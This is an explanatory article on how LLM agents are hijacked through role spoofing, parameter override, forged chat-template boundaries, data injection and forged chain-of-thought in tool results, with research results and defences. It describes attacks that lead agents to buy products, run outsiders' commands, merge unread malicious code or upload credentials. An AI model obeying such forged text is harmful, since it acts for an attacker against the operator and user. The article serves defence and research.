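# Role spoofing and parameter override in LLM agent APIs: how tool calls and guardrails are hijacked, and how to defend them

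## How an agent's request is built and which parts carry authority

In a large language model (LLM) agent, the model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The software sends the model a structured request: a list of messages, descriptions of the functions the model may call, and settings such as a length limit. Each message has a role, which labels its source and determines how much weight the model should give its instructions. In role spoofing, an attacker makes a message appear to come from a role they do not hold. In parameter override, an attacker sets a field of the request that the company running the agent meant to set itself, such as the agent's standing instructions or its list of functions. Either attack can lead the agent to take an unauthorized action.

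### One refund, from browser to payment

Suppose an online shop has a support agent with two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The shop is the operator. It writes the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), pays for the model and is responsible for what the agent does. A customer types into a chat window that a kettle arrived broken, and the browser sends this text to the shop's server. The customer is the caller, the party that sends the request. The server adds the system prompt, the tool definitions and the settings, then sends everything to the model API, the interface through which a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic accepts requests.

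The model cannot open the shop's database. It can only request a lookup through a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends the model a request listing the available tools, receives a tool call, runs code with the call's arguments, sends the output in a second request, and receives a final answer or more tool calls. The agent runtime is the software that sends the requests, runs the functions and returns the results.

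In the kettle example, the loop sends the model three requests. The model responds to the first with a call to the lookup tool, and the runtime fetches the order and appends it to the conversation. The model responds to the second with a call to the refund tool, giving an order number and an amount. Before the runtime instructs the payment service, it can apply a guardrail, a check outside the model such as a refund limit or an employee's approval. The third request includes the confirmation, and the model writes a reply that the server sends to the browser.

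The shop's code issues the refund under the shop's credentials, and the model only supplies a line of text. The operator can therefore choose which arguments the model fills in. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, for example, the refund function should have no order-number parameter, and the application should supply the number itself. OpenAI offers this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also helps security, because no text in the conversation can change an order number that the model never writes.

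Operators do not always run the whole loop. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026 announces the public beta of an Agents API, in which OpenAI manages the session, preserves it between turns and can host the environment where the agent works. The operator's own functions, like the refund, still run in the operator's application.

### Who should set each field

In outline, the first of the three requests looks like this:

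```json
{
  "model": "name of the model",
  "messages": [
    { "role": "developer", "content": "the shop's standing instructions" },
    { "role": "user", "content": "the text the customer typed" }
  ],
  "tools": [
    { "name": "look_up_order", "description": "when to use it", "parameters": "argument schema" },
    { "name": "issue_refund", "description": "when to use it", "parameters": "argument schema" }
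  ],
  "tool_choice": "auto",
  "temperature": 0.2,
  "max_output_tokens": 800
}
```

Real field names vary by API. OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents the Responses API, where the message list is `input` and the system prompt can go in a separate `instructions` field. OpenAI treats that field as roughly equivalent to a message with the developer role, and compares developer messages to a function's definition and user messages to its arguments. Anthropic's *Create a Message* documents the equivalent request for Claude models, which has a top-level `system` field for the system prompt and sets the length limit in `max_tokens`.

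| Part of the request | What it governs | Who ought to control it |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | Which model answers, and at what price | Operator |
| System prompt | The agent's purpose and rules | Operator |
| Newest user message | What the customer wants | Caller, for the text; the operator's server attaches the role |
| Earlier assistant and tool messages | What the model takes to have happened so far | Operator's server, from its own records |
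| `tools` | Which functions exist and how the model understands them | Operator, including for tools from outside suppliers |
| `tool_choice` | Whether the model may, must or must not call a tool | Operator |
| `temperature` or effort level | Randomness of the output, or how much work goes into it | Operator, or the caller within a range the operator sets |
| `max_output_tokens` | Length of a response, and so part of its cost | Operator |

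The customer should control only one entry in the right-hand column, the text of the newest message. The shop should decide everything else, and its server has to enforce that division because the provider receives only a valid request under the shop's key. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, a model behind the API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

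Some of these fields do less than their names suggest. OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` caps only calls to the provider's built-in tools, such as web search, so the shop's runtime has to count refund calls itself. In the Responses API, temperature runs from 0 to 2, and higher values make the output more random. However, OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and Anthropic documents an effort level but no temperature field. What a caller could gain by setting a field therefore depends on the model.

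Conversation history deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because whoever sends the request can write any history they like. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that the Messages API is stateless, so the application sends the full history every time, and the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. Developers have a legitimate reason to write these turns themselves, which is to show a model the style of answer they want. OpenAI can store a conversation and continue it from the identifier of an earlier response, but the earlier `instructions` do not carry over. If the server does not send them again, the agent runs that turn without its rules.

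### How messages become one stream of tokens

Before OpenAI's API had roles, developers sent its models a single string through a completions API, as the security consultancy Include Security recounted in January 2024. Developers joined their instructions and the user's text into that string, and nothing in the request marked where one ended and the other began. Include Security compared the role-based API that followed to a prepared statement in SQL, a database technique that keeps a query separate from the values a user supplies. The role-based API provides weaker separation, because a database keeps the two apart through execution, whereas an LLM, as Include Security acknowledged, eventually receives everything joined together.

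The chat template is the set of formatting rules that joins the list of messages into a single stream of tokens, the numbered words and word fragments that a model processes. In a typical template, each message begins with a start marker and the name of its role, and finishes with an end marker. These markers are special tokens, reserved vocabulary items that ordinary text should never produce. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), written for the security company HiddenLayer, gives the example of a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens whose special tokens are numbered 128,001 and above.

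A customer can't create a marker by typing it, because the software converts the content of every message into ordinary tokens before it joins the messages with special tokens. Typed characters that look like a marker have by then been split into ordinary text fragments. Yeung shows the difference for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The genuine opening of a system message takes three tokens, while the same characters typed as plain text take thirteen. The word "system" has the same token number in both versions, because the vocabulary reserves the markers but not the role name between them.

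A marker means nothing to a model until the model is trained to use it. After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model only continues whatever it receives. In Yeung's example, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 tries to complete a greeting instead of answering it. Developers then fine-tune the model on many conversations in the template's format, and it learns to respond as the assistant. The model therefore learns to separate the shop's words from the customer's through training, whereas an operating system enforces the separation between two accounts by refusing forbidden actions.

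Tool definitions and results also become part of the model's input. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax it has trained the model on, so the refund tool's description sits next to the most authoritative text in the conversation. OpenAI has a separate role for tool output, while Anthropic's API expects the application to return a result as a typed block inside a user message. In Anthropic's format, an order record and a customer's complaint can therefore arrive under the same role, and the block type distinguishes them.

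### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy is the order of priority a model is trained to follow when instructions from different roles conflict. In OpenAI's version, the highest level is "root", the rules in the Model Spec that no message can override. The next levels, in descending order, are system messages from OpenAI itself, developer messages, user messages, and guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Assistant messages and tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted or untrusted text inside any other message. OpenAI keeps the system role for itself and gives operators the developer role, whereas Anthropic's `system` field holds what the operator wrote. In both cases, "system prompt" means the operator's standing instructions.

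Suppose a developer message limits the shop's refunds to thirty days. If a customer asks for a refund on day forty, the agent should decline because the request conflicts with that message. If the same customer asks for the answer in Spanish, the agent should comply because no higher-authority message forbids it. If the order record contains an instruction to refund the full amount, the agent should treat it as information about the order and not follow it, because it arrived in a tool message.

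As an exception, an instruction with authority may delegate some of that authority to content that otherwise has none, and operators can do this without noticing. For example, if a system prompt tells the agent to follow the handling notes in each order record, anyone who can write a handling note can influence refunds. A model that followed a malicious note would then be obeying the hierarchy, and the fault would lie in the delegation.

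An instruction takes its rank from the message that contains it, and in OpenAI's scheme the application, never the model, sets the role of a message. This works only if the software attaches the right role and the model respects it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect the document, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because models can generalise from it in unintended ways. Yeung argues that roles and system prompts steer a model only with some probability, so a workflow that handles money also needs controls outside the model. This is a vendor's advice, but OpenAI's admission supports it. The order of authority appears stable, since the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the Model Spec revision of 18 August 2026 do not mention the levels of authority.

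### Two failures and three attackers

Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from a more trusted one. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent, as when a customer types a message meant to override the shop's refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text reaches the model through something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page, a file or the result of a tool call. For example, the shop's order records might include a gift message, in which the sender could have written instructions to the agent.

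Two different things can go wrong. First, the model can misjudge a source, which researchers call role confusion. For example, the shop's server might build a correct request, with the right role on every message, and the model might still treat the gift message as though the shop had written it. Second, the software can accept something it should have refused. For example, the browser's request might include an extra message with the developer role, which the shop's server copies into its request to the model, a mistake web developers know more generally as mass assignment. The model then obeys the developer message, as it was trained to do.

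The distinction determines which repairs can work. Better training might help with the gift message, but it cannot help with the copied developer message, because nothing the model receives shows that the message is illegitimate. Strict validation of request fields stops the copied message but not the gift message, which arrives inside a well-formed tool result. Parameter override always depends on software that accepts input it should reject. Role spoofing can exploit either that weakness or one in the model, and it is often unclear from attack reports which was at fault.

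What an attacker can do also depends on which parts of the request they control. The caller controls the text of the user message and any other field that the shop's server forwards unchecked. If the browser stores the transcript and sends it back with each turn, the caller can also change the conversation history. A caller who obtains the shop's API key can bypass its server and write the whole request.

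An attacker who writes content that the agent reads controls much less of the request. This attacker cannot set a role, a tool list or a temperature, and can only place text where the agent will find it, so the attack works only if the model gives that text authority it lacks. But the attacker needs no account and no contact with the shop's server, and the text takes effect in someone else's session, with that person's permissions. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests this situation with 97 realistic agent tasks and 629 security test cases. It plants injections where untrusted text would naturally appear in simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat software. Fixed checks on the final state of that software, such as whether an email went out, determine whether an attack succeeded, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes.

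OpenAI's API accepts tools from third-party servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. If the shop adds a courier's parcel-tracking tool this way, the courier writes the name and description that tell the model about the tool, receives the arguments the model sends, and writes the result the model reads next. The description is the most useful of these to an attacker because it can influence the model before the agent ever calls the tool.

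## Forged message boundaries in text the agent reads

The gift message in the shop's order record reaches the model inside a tool result, which carries no authority. An attacker who writes the gift message can try to make the tool result appear to end early. They imitate the marker that closes a tool result, then the marker that opens an operator or user message, and then add an instruction. If the model treats the fake markers as real, the instruction seems to come from the shop or the customer, even though the attacker never touched the request.

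A forged message boundary can work in two ways. The tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens, may turn the attacker's characters into real special tokens, which is a programming error that developers can fix completely. The model may also treat the characters as a boundary even when they remain ordinary text, and correct tokenization does not prevent this.

### Text that becomes a special token

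Software that tokenizes each message separately and adds the markers afterwards avoids the programming error. Much of the software for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, instead writes the markers and messages into one string and then tokenizes the whole string. The tokenizer replaces any text that matches an entry in its table of special tokens with that token's reserved number, whether the text came from the template or from a gift message. The attacker only needs to know how the marker is spelled, which developers publish along with the model.

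Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a warning from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who considered the worst results equivalent to SQL injection. By default, OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error if it finds a special token in the text, according to a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. Rejecting the text is safe, but it gets in the way of people who have good reasons to write about special tokens. On Sourcegraph's forum, krzysztop asked in *Disallowed special token found* how to get the company's coding tool to accept teaching material about LLMs, and learned that the tool rejected the files by design.

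*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models and found that text in a user message could produce a special token in every one. The usual remedy is an option called `split_special_tokens`, which breaks such text into ordinary fragments, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained open to forgery with it on. The option covers only the tokens that a configuration file declares special, and many developers leave out the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. It failed on 84.7% of the Qwen tokenizers and on none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Those models use 67 different tokenizer set-ups, and the option missed tool markers in 33 of them. An operator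 who turns the option on may therefore protect the system prompt's markers but not those around tool results, which bring in untrusted text.

Yang and colleagues fix the error by separating two jobs that one function usually does. The template code writes the reserved numbers directly, and a second encoder, whose table of special tokens is empty, handles everything else. If *E(t)* is the set of tokens this encoder produces from a text *t*, and *C* is the set of the template's special tokens, then *E(t)* ∩ *C* = ∅ for every *t*, however an attacker spells the markers. Yang and colleagues also tested 16,415 altered versions of the markers. With no defence, 27.3% produced a special token, compared with 5.1% with the usual option and none with the new encoder. Prompts without an attack produced the same tokens as before.

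Only the party that runs the tokenizer can apply this fix. A company that calls a hosted model has to rely on the provider, and a server that accepts token IDs directly from callers gets no protection from the fix.

### Text that only resembles a boundary

To find out how much of a forged boundary's power comes from the special token, Zhan and colleagues gave agents the same poisoned tool result in two encodings. One contained special tokens, and the other spelled out the same characters in ordinary fragments. Because fragments add between 7 and 33 tokens, the researchers also built a control that kept the special tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere until the lengths matched. They call the resulting difference the identity gap:

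> identity gap = attack success with special tokens, at matched length − attack success with fragments

In this experiment, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent called a tool that the attacker had named. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of poisoned tool results, the gap in this rate was between 39 and 66 percentage points for Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. It was only 8 points for Qwen3-8B, because the model could work out the forged message from its spelling while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the gap grew to 50 points.

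Attackers can also look for ordinary tokens to use in place of a marker. A model represents each token as a learned vector, and some ordinary tokens have vectors close to a marker's. On Llama-3.1, using the vector of the nearest ordinary token restored the attack, and an adaptive attacker found such neighbours in three of the four model families. A tokenizer can't ban these tokens because they are part of the ordinary vocabulary.

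Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their basic test, which gave five models simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. A forged user message succeeded 99.9% of the time with special tokens and 92.8% of the time after the repair. A misspelled imitation succeeded 93.0% of the time. But these models were easy to attack, since they followed the same order about 62% of the time with no forged boundary.

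The results differed when the system prompt told the model to treat the user message as data. Llama-3.1-8B then followed a plain-text order in 4.1% of cases and a forged user message in 98.3%. Correct tokenization, which encodes the forged boundary as ordinary text, lowered the second rate to 50.0%. For Ministral-3-8B, the three rates were 0.0%, 99.0% and 23.3%. Correct tokenization therefore seems to matter most when a model already resists plain-text orders, which is also when an operator would want to run it as an agent, but it left both models vulnerable to forged boundaries.

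### ChatInject

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, showed how much forged message boundaries can add to an attack on an agent. Their attacker controls the content of one tool result and can't see the user's request or the system prompt. They tested each attack in four versions. Two gave the same order, once in plain text and once inside forged system and user messages. The other two used an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user gradually justifies the attacker's request and an assistant agrees to it, once in plain text and once with forged boundaries around every turn.

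They ran six models with published templates on three of AgentDojo's simulated settings: banking, travel and team chat. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Plain order | Forged order | Plain conversation | Forged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-oss | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama-4 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
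| Kimi-K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |

The forged boundary raised the average success rate of a simple order from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%, and the forged conversation reached 52.33%. On AgentDojo, however, Llama-4 and Kimi-K2 followed the forged order more often than the forged conversation.

These attacks also disrupt the user's task. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of user tasks without an attack and 28.3% when Chang and colleagues inserted the forged order. The user might therefore notice that something had gone wrong, though perhaps only after the agent had acted.

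The chat templates of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are secret, so Chang and colleagues attacked these models with templates from open-weight models. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o followed 6.4% of plain-text orders and 40.1% of orders in the template of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. On InjecAgent, Grok-3 followed 2.3% of plain-text orders and 50.9% of those in a template from Google's Gemma. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception, since five of the seven borrowed templates did worse than plain text on AgentDojo. Among open-weight models, a borrowed template worked better the more closely it resembled the target's own. An attacker who does not know which model an agent uses can put several templates into one payload. This beat plain text on all three models on which Chang and colleagues tested it.

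The defences that relied on instructions to the model failed. Chang and colleagues tried warning the model in advance, placing delimiters around tool results and repeating the user's request after them. On Qwen-3 and Grok-3, the forged attacks still succeeded more often against these defences than plain attacks did with no defence in place. Two separate detectors reduced the success rate, but they discarded the entire tool result if they flagged any part of it, so the agent often had no tool output to use.

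### Automated search for templates

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-picked templates with a search. Its system, Phantom, starts from 78 known templates and generates more than 20,000 variants, using language models for the larger changes and fixed rules for the smaller ones. A small model then turns each template into a short list of numbers, so that similar templates get similar numbers. For up to 100 rounds, an optimisation method uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose the next one.

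Phantom asks the target model to number its replies, then uses a candidate template to insert a fabricated reply. If the model's next number counts the fabricated reply, the template has produced role confusion and scores well. This means Phantom doesn't need to attempt a harmful action in every round.

On AgentDojo, the templates Phantom found succeeded 79.76% of the time on average, mostly against closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Unmodified templates from related open-weight models succeeded 54.09% of the time, and plain orders 39.86%. The strongest defence tested, a detector, cut Phantom's success rate on Qwen-Flash from 55.84% to 12.34% in AgentDojo's office setting. But when GPT-4o faced plain orders, the detector also cut the share of user tasks the model completed from 77.92% to 37.01%.

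Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company and found 70 distinct vulnerabilities. They hid forged templates in web pages, image metadata and source code. The consequences included command execution, leaks of private data and repeated tool calls that used up resources. In one case, a comment on a public web page gave them full control of a cloud desktop run by Agentbay, an agent service on Alibaba Cloud. They say vendors confirmed the vulnerabilities. The count does not give a failure rate for commercial agents, because one agent can have several vulnerabilities and all 942 agents came from a single company.

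Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax, not special tokens. When they split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues dispute the conclusion. Deng and colleagues had selected cases where the attack already worked, and a partial loss of influence might barely change a probability that starts near 100%. Qwen3-8B was also the only model in Zhan and colleagues' main test for which the special token mattered little. Deng and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that the attack can work without special tokens on one model than that it does so on models in general.

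### Forged facts instead of forged orders

An attacker can also corrupt the information an agent uses to carry out the user's instructions, without changing the instructions themselves. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. A tool result usually mixes trusted facts from the tool, such as an email's sender, with text written by a stranger, such as the email's body, and uses punctuation to separate them. If the body contains text that looks like the start of another email, the model may treat it as a second email from a sender the attacker chose.

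In the shop, a gift message could imitate an extra field in the order record, showing that a manager approved a full refund. The message would not tell the agent to do anything. The agent would follow the shop's rules but apply them to a false record.

Choi and colleagues express the difference by comparing where the attacker's text ends up in the model's interpretation. In a simplified version of their notation, *I* is the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text:

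```text
Instruction injection:  LLM(I, T, U + A)  ≈  LLM(I + A, T, U)
Agent data injection:   LLM(I, T, U + A)  ≈  LLM(I, T + A, U)
```

In both cases the attacker can write only to the untrusted data. An instruction injection succeeds when the model treats *A* as part of its instructions, and a data injection succeeds when it treats *A* as supplied by the tool itself.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on working products. Browser agents such as Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser give the model a summary of the page in which every button has an identifier. The researchers wrote a product review that imitated an entry for a "Read More" button but used the identifier of the "Buy Now" button. When the agent tried to read more reviews, it bought the product instead. The attack failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser because the attacker could not predict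 its random identifiers.

Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first, the user asks the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. An outsider has posted a comment containing text made to look like a separate comment from the maintainer, and the agent proposes to run the outsider's command. In the second, the description of a code contribution contains a fake record of the agent inspecting the code and finding nothing wrong. The agent treats the inspection as complete and moves to merge malicious code it has never read. The agents ask for the user's approval before acting, but they justify the request with the same false information.

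The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a language model can accept approximate punctuation that a conventional parser would reject. In tests on JSON, a data format that puts names and values in quotation marks, GPT-5.2 returned the attacker's data 43.3% of the time when curly quotes replaced straight ones, and 38.8% of the time when dollar signs did so. Structure mattered more than the exact characters. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a complete imitation of a record succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that did not form a valid record. On web-page summaries, success ranged from 33.3% to 100.0%.

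Filters that look for instructions miss the attack because it contains none. Choi and colleagues ran 108 data injections and 935 of AgentDojo's instruction injections against an agent using GPT-5.2. With no added defence, the data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time and the instruction injections 0.2%. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming text, detected 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections.

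Checking the agent's actions against the user's request does not help much either, because clicking a button or applying a maintainer's fix is what the user asked for. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, a model that makes this comparison, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. It referred the other 14 to a human but identified the injected data as the reason in only one.

This is strong evidence that a low success rate for hidden orders is a poor guide to an agent's exposure to false data. It is weaker evidence about how often such attacks would succeed in practice, since the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and tested the defences on a single model. The attacker must also know how the agent formats its data. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team had used persuasive prompts to extract hidden formats from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. He also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic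 had confirmed the attack, and that he knew of no fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

### Where escaping, stripping and safe tokenization stop

Developers have long cleaned untrusted text by removing dangerous characters or rewriting them in a harmless form. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of this with their tokenizer repair, in the basic test where the system prompt only states the task. Stripping deletes the markers, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping replaces them with look-alike characters. The last column shows how accurately the models could copy, count or edit markers in harmless text, which matters when an agent works on code or documentation. All figures are percentages.

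| Treatment | Forged user message succeeds | Forged system message succeeds | Forged tool result succeeds | Accuracy on harmless text with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 8.5 |
| Stripping | 74.6 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 77.8 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 94.7 | 59.7 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Tokenizer repair | 92.8 | 68.0 | 7.4 | 59.9 |

The repair did best against forged tool results, although nearly all of that improvement came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Stripping did best against forged user messages because it removes the visible imitation as well as the special token. Every treatment made the forged system message succeed more often. Without a working boundary, the attacker's order stays inside the user's message, and these models followed orders placed there. An operator who cleans the text therefore still needs a model that resists plain orders.

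Stripping also works only if the filter recognises the marker. Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in their forged templates, enough to get past a filter that looks for exact matches, and the attacks still worked better than plain text on all three models they tested. Deng and colleagues tested an actual filter that removed tags from tool results, and it reduced Phantom's success rate on Qwen-Flash only from 55.84% to 50.00%.

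But resembling the real template is not always enough. When Chang and colleagues rewrote the templates in look-alike characters from other alphabets, success on Qwen-3 dropped from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as for a plain order. Deng and colleagues found that HTML-escaping the angle brackets cut the probability of the attacker's tool call on Qwen3-8B to 46.29%, and removing the brackets cut it to 0.05%. Thorough cleaning can work for a particular model and template, but neither result carries over to attacks that can try thousands of other spellings.

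Agent data injection is even harder to prevent by cleaning the input. Software normally escapes a quotation mark in JSON by putting a backslash before it. Choi and colleagues' standard attack used quotation marks escaped this way, and GPT-5.2 still accepted the false data in 41.8% of cases. Removing quotes, brackets and similar characters reduced the attack's success rate on JSON to 0.0–3.0% across the six models, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths. Accuracy on harmless JSON tasks fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%.

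A random tag does less damage. Choi and colleagues added six unpredictable characters to the name of each genuine field and told the model to trust only fields with the right tag. The attack's success rate on JSON fell to 3.0% or less on every model. On web pages, where the random characters replaced the button identifiers, the attack always failed unless the attacker guessed the right identifier, and then it succeeded 60.0% to 100.0% of the time.

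In the full agent test, random tags reduced the success rate of data injections from 49.1% to 28.7%. The agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks with the tags and 86.5% without them. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, when asked to total an account's transactions, the agent included the false one even though its fields had the wrong tag.

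## How models decide who is speaking

Forged boundaries often work even when the tokenizer has encoded them as ordinary text and every real marker in the model's input is correct. The gift message in the shop's order record sits between real markers that identify it as tool output, but the model can still follow it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds rather than from the markers.

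Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognise the gift message as tool output and ignore any order in it, however the attacker phrases it. It can also recognise a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a password file, and refuse because of the content, but this may fail when an attacker finds new wording. A refusal looks the same from outside either way, so the researchers examined what happens inside the model.

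### Measuring the role a model assigns to text

At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. A probe trained to predict roles on ordinary conversations could learn to recognise the style of writing and ignore the role markers, because users tend to ask questions and tools tend to return data.

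Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapping every passage in each role's markers in turn. Since the words were identical under every role, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations. They also added filler text so that the probe could not infer a passage's role from its position.

One of the roles was the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), which is the working text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. For a token *t* with activations *h*, the probe estimates the probability of each role:

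```text
CoTness(t)  = P(reasoning | h)
Userness(t) = P(user | h)
```

Ye and colleagues first tested a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. When they removed all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness. The probe had learned only the effect of markers, so the style of reasoning must produce much the same activations as the reasoning marker.

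User text gave a similar result in four open-weight models. Messages from real users had a Userness of 84% to almost 100% inside user markers and 76% to 88% inside tool markers. The probe never gave them more than a 20% probability of being tool output. A model could therefore read a gift message that sounds like a customer as the customer's words, even with the right markers around it.

### Forged reasoning in a tool result

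A model normally acts on conclusions it has already reached, so its reasoning is a valuable role for an attacker to imitate. In an attack that Ye and colleagues call CoT Forgery, the attacker adds fake reasoning, written in the target model's style, which concludes that the requested action is allowed. In ordinary chat, this made several models comply with harmful requests they had almost always refused.

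The researchers also tested the attack on agents with command-line access. They asked each agent to summarise a Wikipedia page containing a hidden order to upload a file of credentials. Each of the 100 pages had one version with the order alone and another with forged reasoning added. The order alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. With forged reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. After reading the page, the agent first noted that it should not upload secrets, but then followed the forged reasoning and sent the file.

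Two controls on the chat benchmark suggest that the success of forged reasoning depends on more than its argument. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the forgeries in plain prose while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

On gpt-oss-20b, rewriting forged reasoning from the clipped fragments typical of the model into standard sentences reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%. Replacing just one two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. Rewriting also lowered the forgeries' average CoTness, the probe's score, from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%. This is good evidence that the forgery works in chat because of its style. The rewriting test did not cover agents, so it is unknown how much rewriting would weaken the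 attack on them.

### Does confusion predict compliance?

Most injections contain no forged reasoning, so Ye and colleagues ran a second agent experiment with an ordinary command. They placed the same command, word for word, in 212 different frames. Some frames stated in plain words who was speaking, others copied message headers from other models' chat templates, and some gave no sign of a role. They then measured the Userness of the command only, excluding the frame.

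In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Frames that attributed the order to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. An attacker can apparently change how a model represents an order by claiming that the user sent it.

Frames that declare the user role might be better attacks for reasons unrelated to Userness, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for each frame's declared role. The probe's Userness score still predicted success. The fitted coefficient implies that a ten-point rise in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Showing that role confusion causes the behaviour is harder, because a new frame can also change things the probe does not measure. A direct test would change the model's activations while keeping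 the text the same.

A model can also fail to act on information that its activations contain. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, yet its activations still contained a readable signal about how to resolve the conflict. Some failures of the instruction hierarchy may therefore happen after the model has told the two sources apart, and better perception of roles would not be enough to prevent those.

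### Cues from content and cues from structure

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) divides the cues that models use to assign roles into content and structure. Content includes the style and meaning of a message, so a polite request for a refund looks like a customer's message and a block of JSON looks like a tool result. Structure includes the markers, role names and layout around the message. The only reliable structural cue is a real special token followed by a role name.

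The reliable rule is easy to compute. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, needs only two layers to follow it. In simplified form, their network calculates a score that is positive for the user and negative for a tool:

```text
role score = (1 − w) × content evidence + w × named role

content evidence = average of log [ P(token | user) / P(token | tool) ]
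named role       = +1 for user, −1 for tool, read after the latest start marker
```

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the network relies on structure, and *η* sets how much a fake start marker counts compared with a real one. When *w* = 1 and *η* = 0, the network identifies the true role even if the conversation contains an injection. When *w* = 1 and *η* = 1, it outputs the role named after the most recent marker, real or fake.

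In a conversation without fake markers, every value of *η* gives exactly the same activations and scores, so training on such conversations does not favor the safe value. The proof shows what a small network could learn but does not establish which rule a commercial model has learned.

Edelman and colleagues built a test called "Who Said What" to study real models. They gave a model a conversation, quoted a short phrase that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

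The researchers tested the two types of cue separately. To test misleading content, they combined several genuine messages into one, so that a tool result might contain a user's words but no fake markers. To test fake structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue about who was speaking, and put imitation markers around some of it. They tried several styles of marker and used the most effective one for each model.

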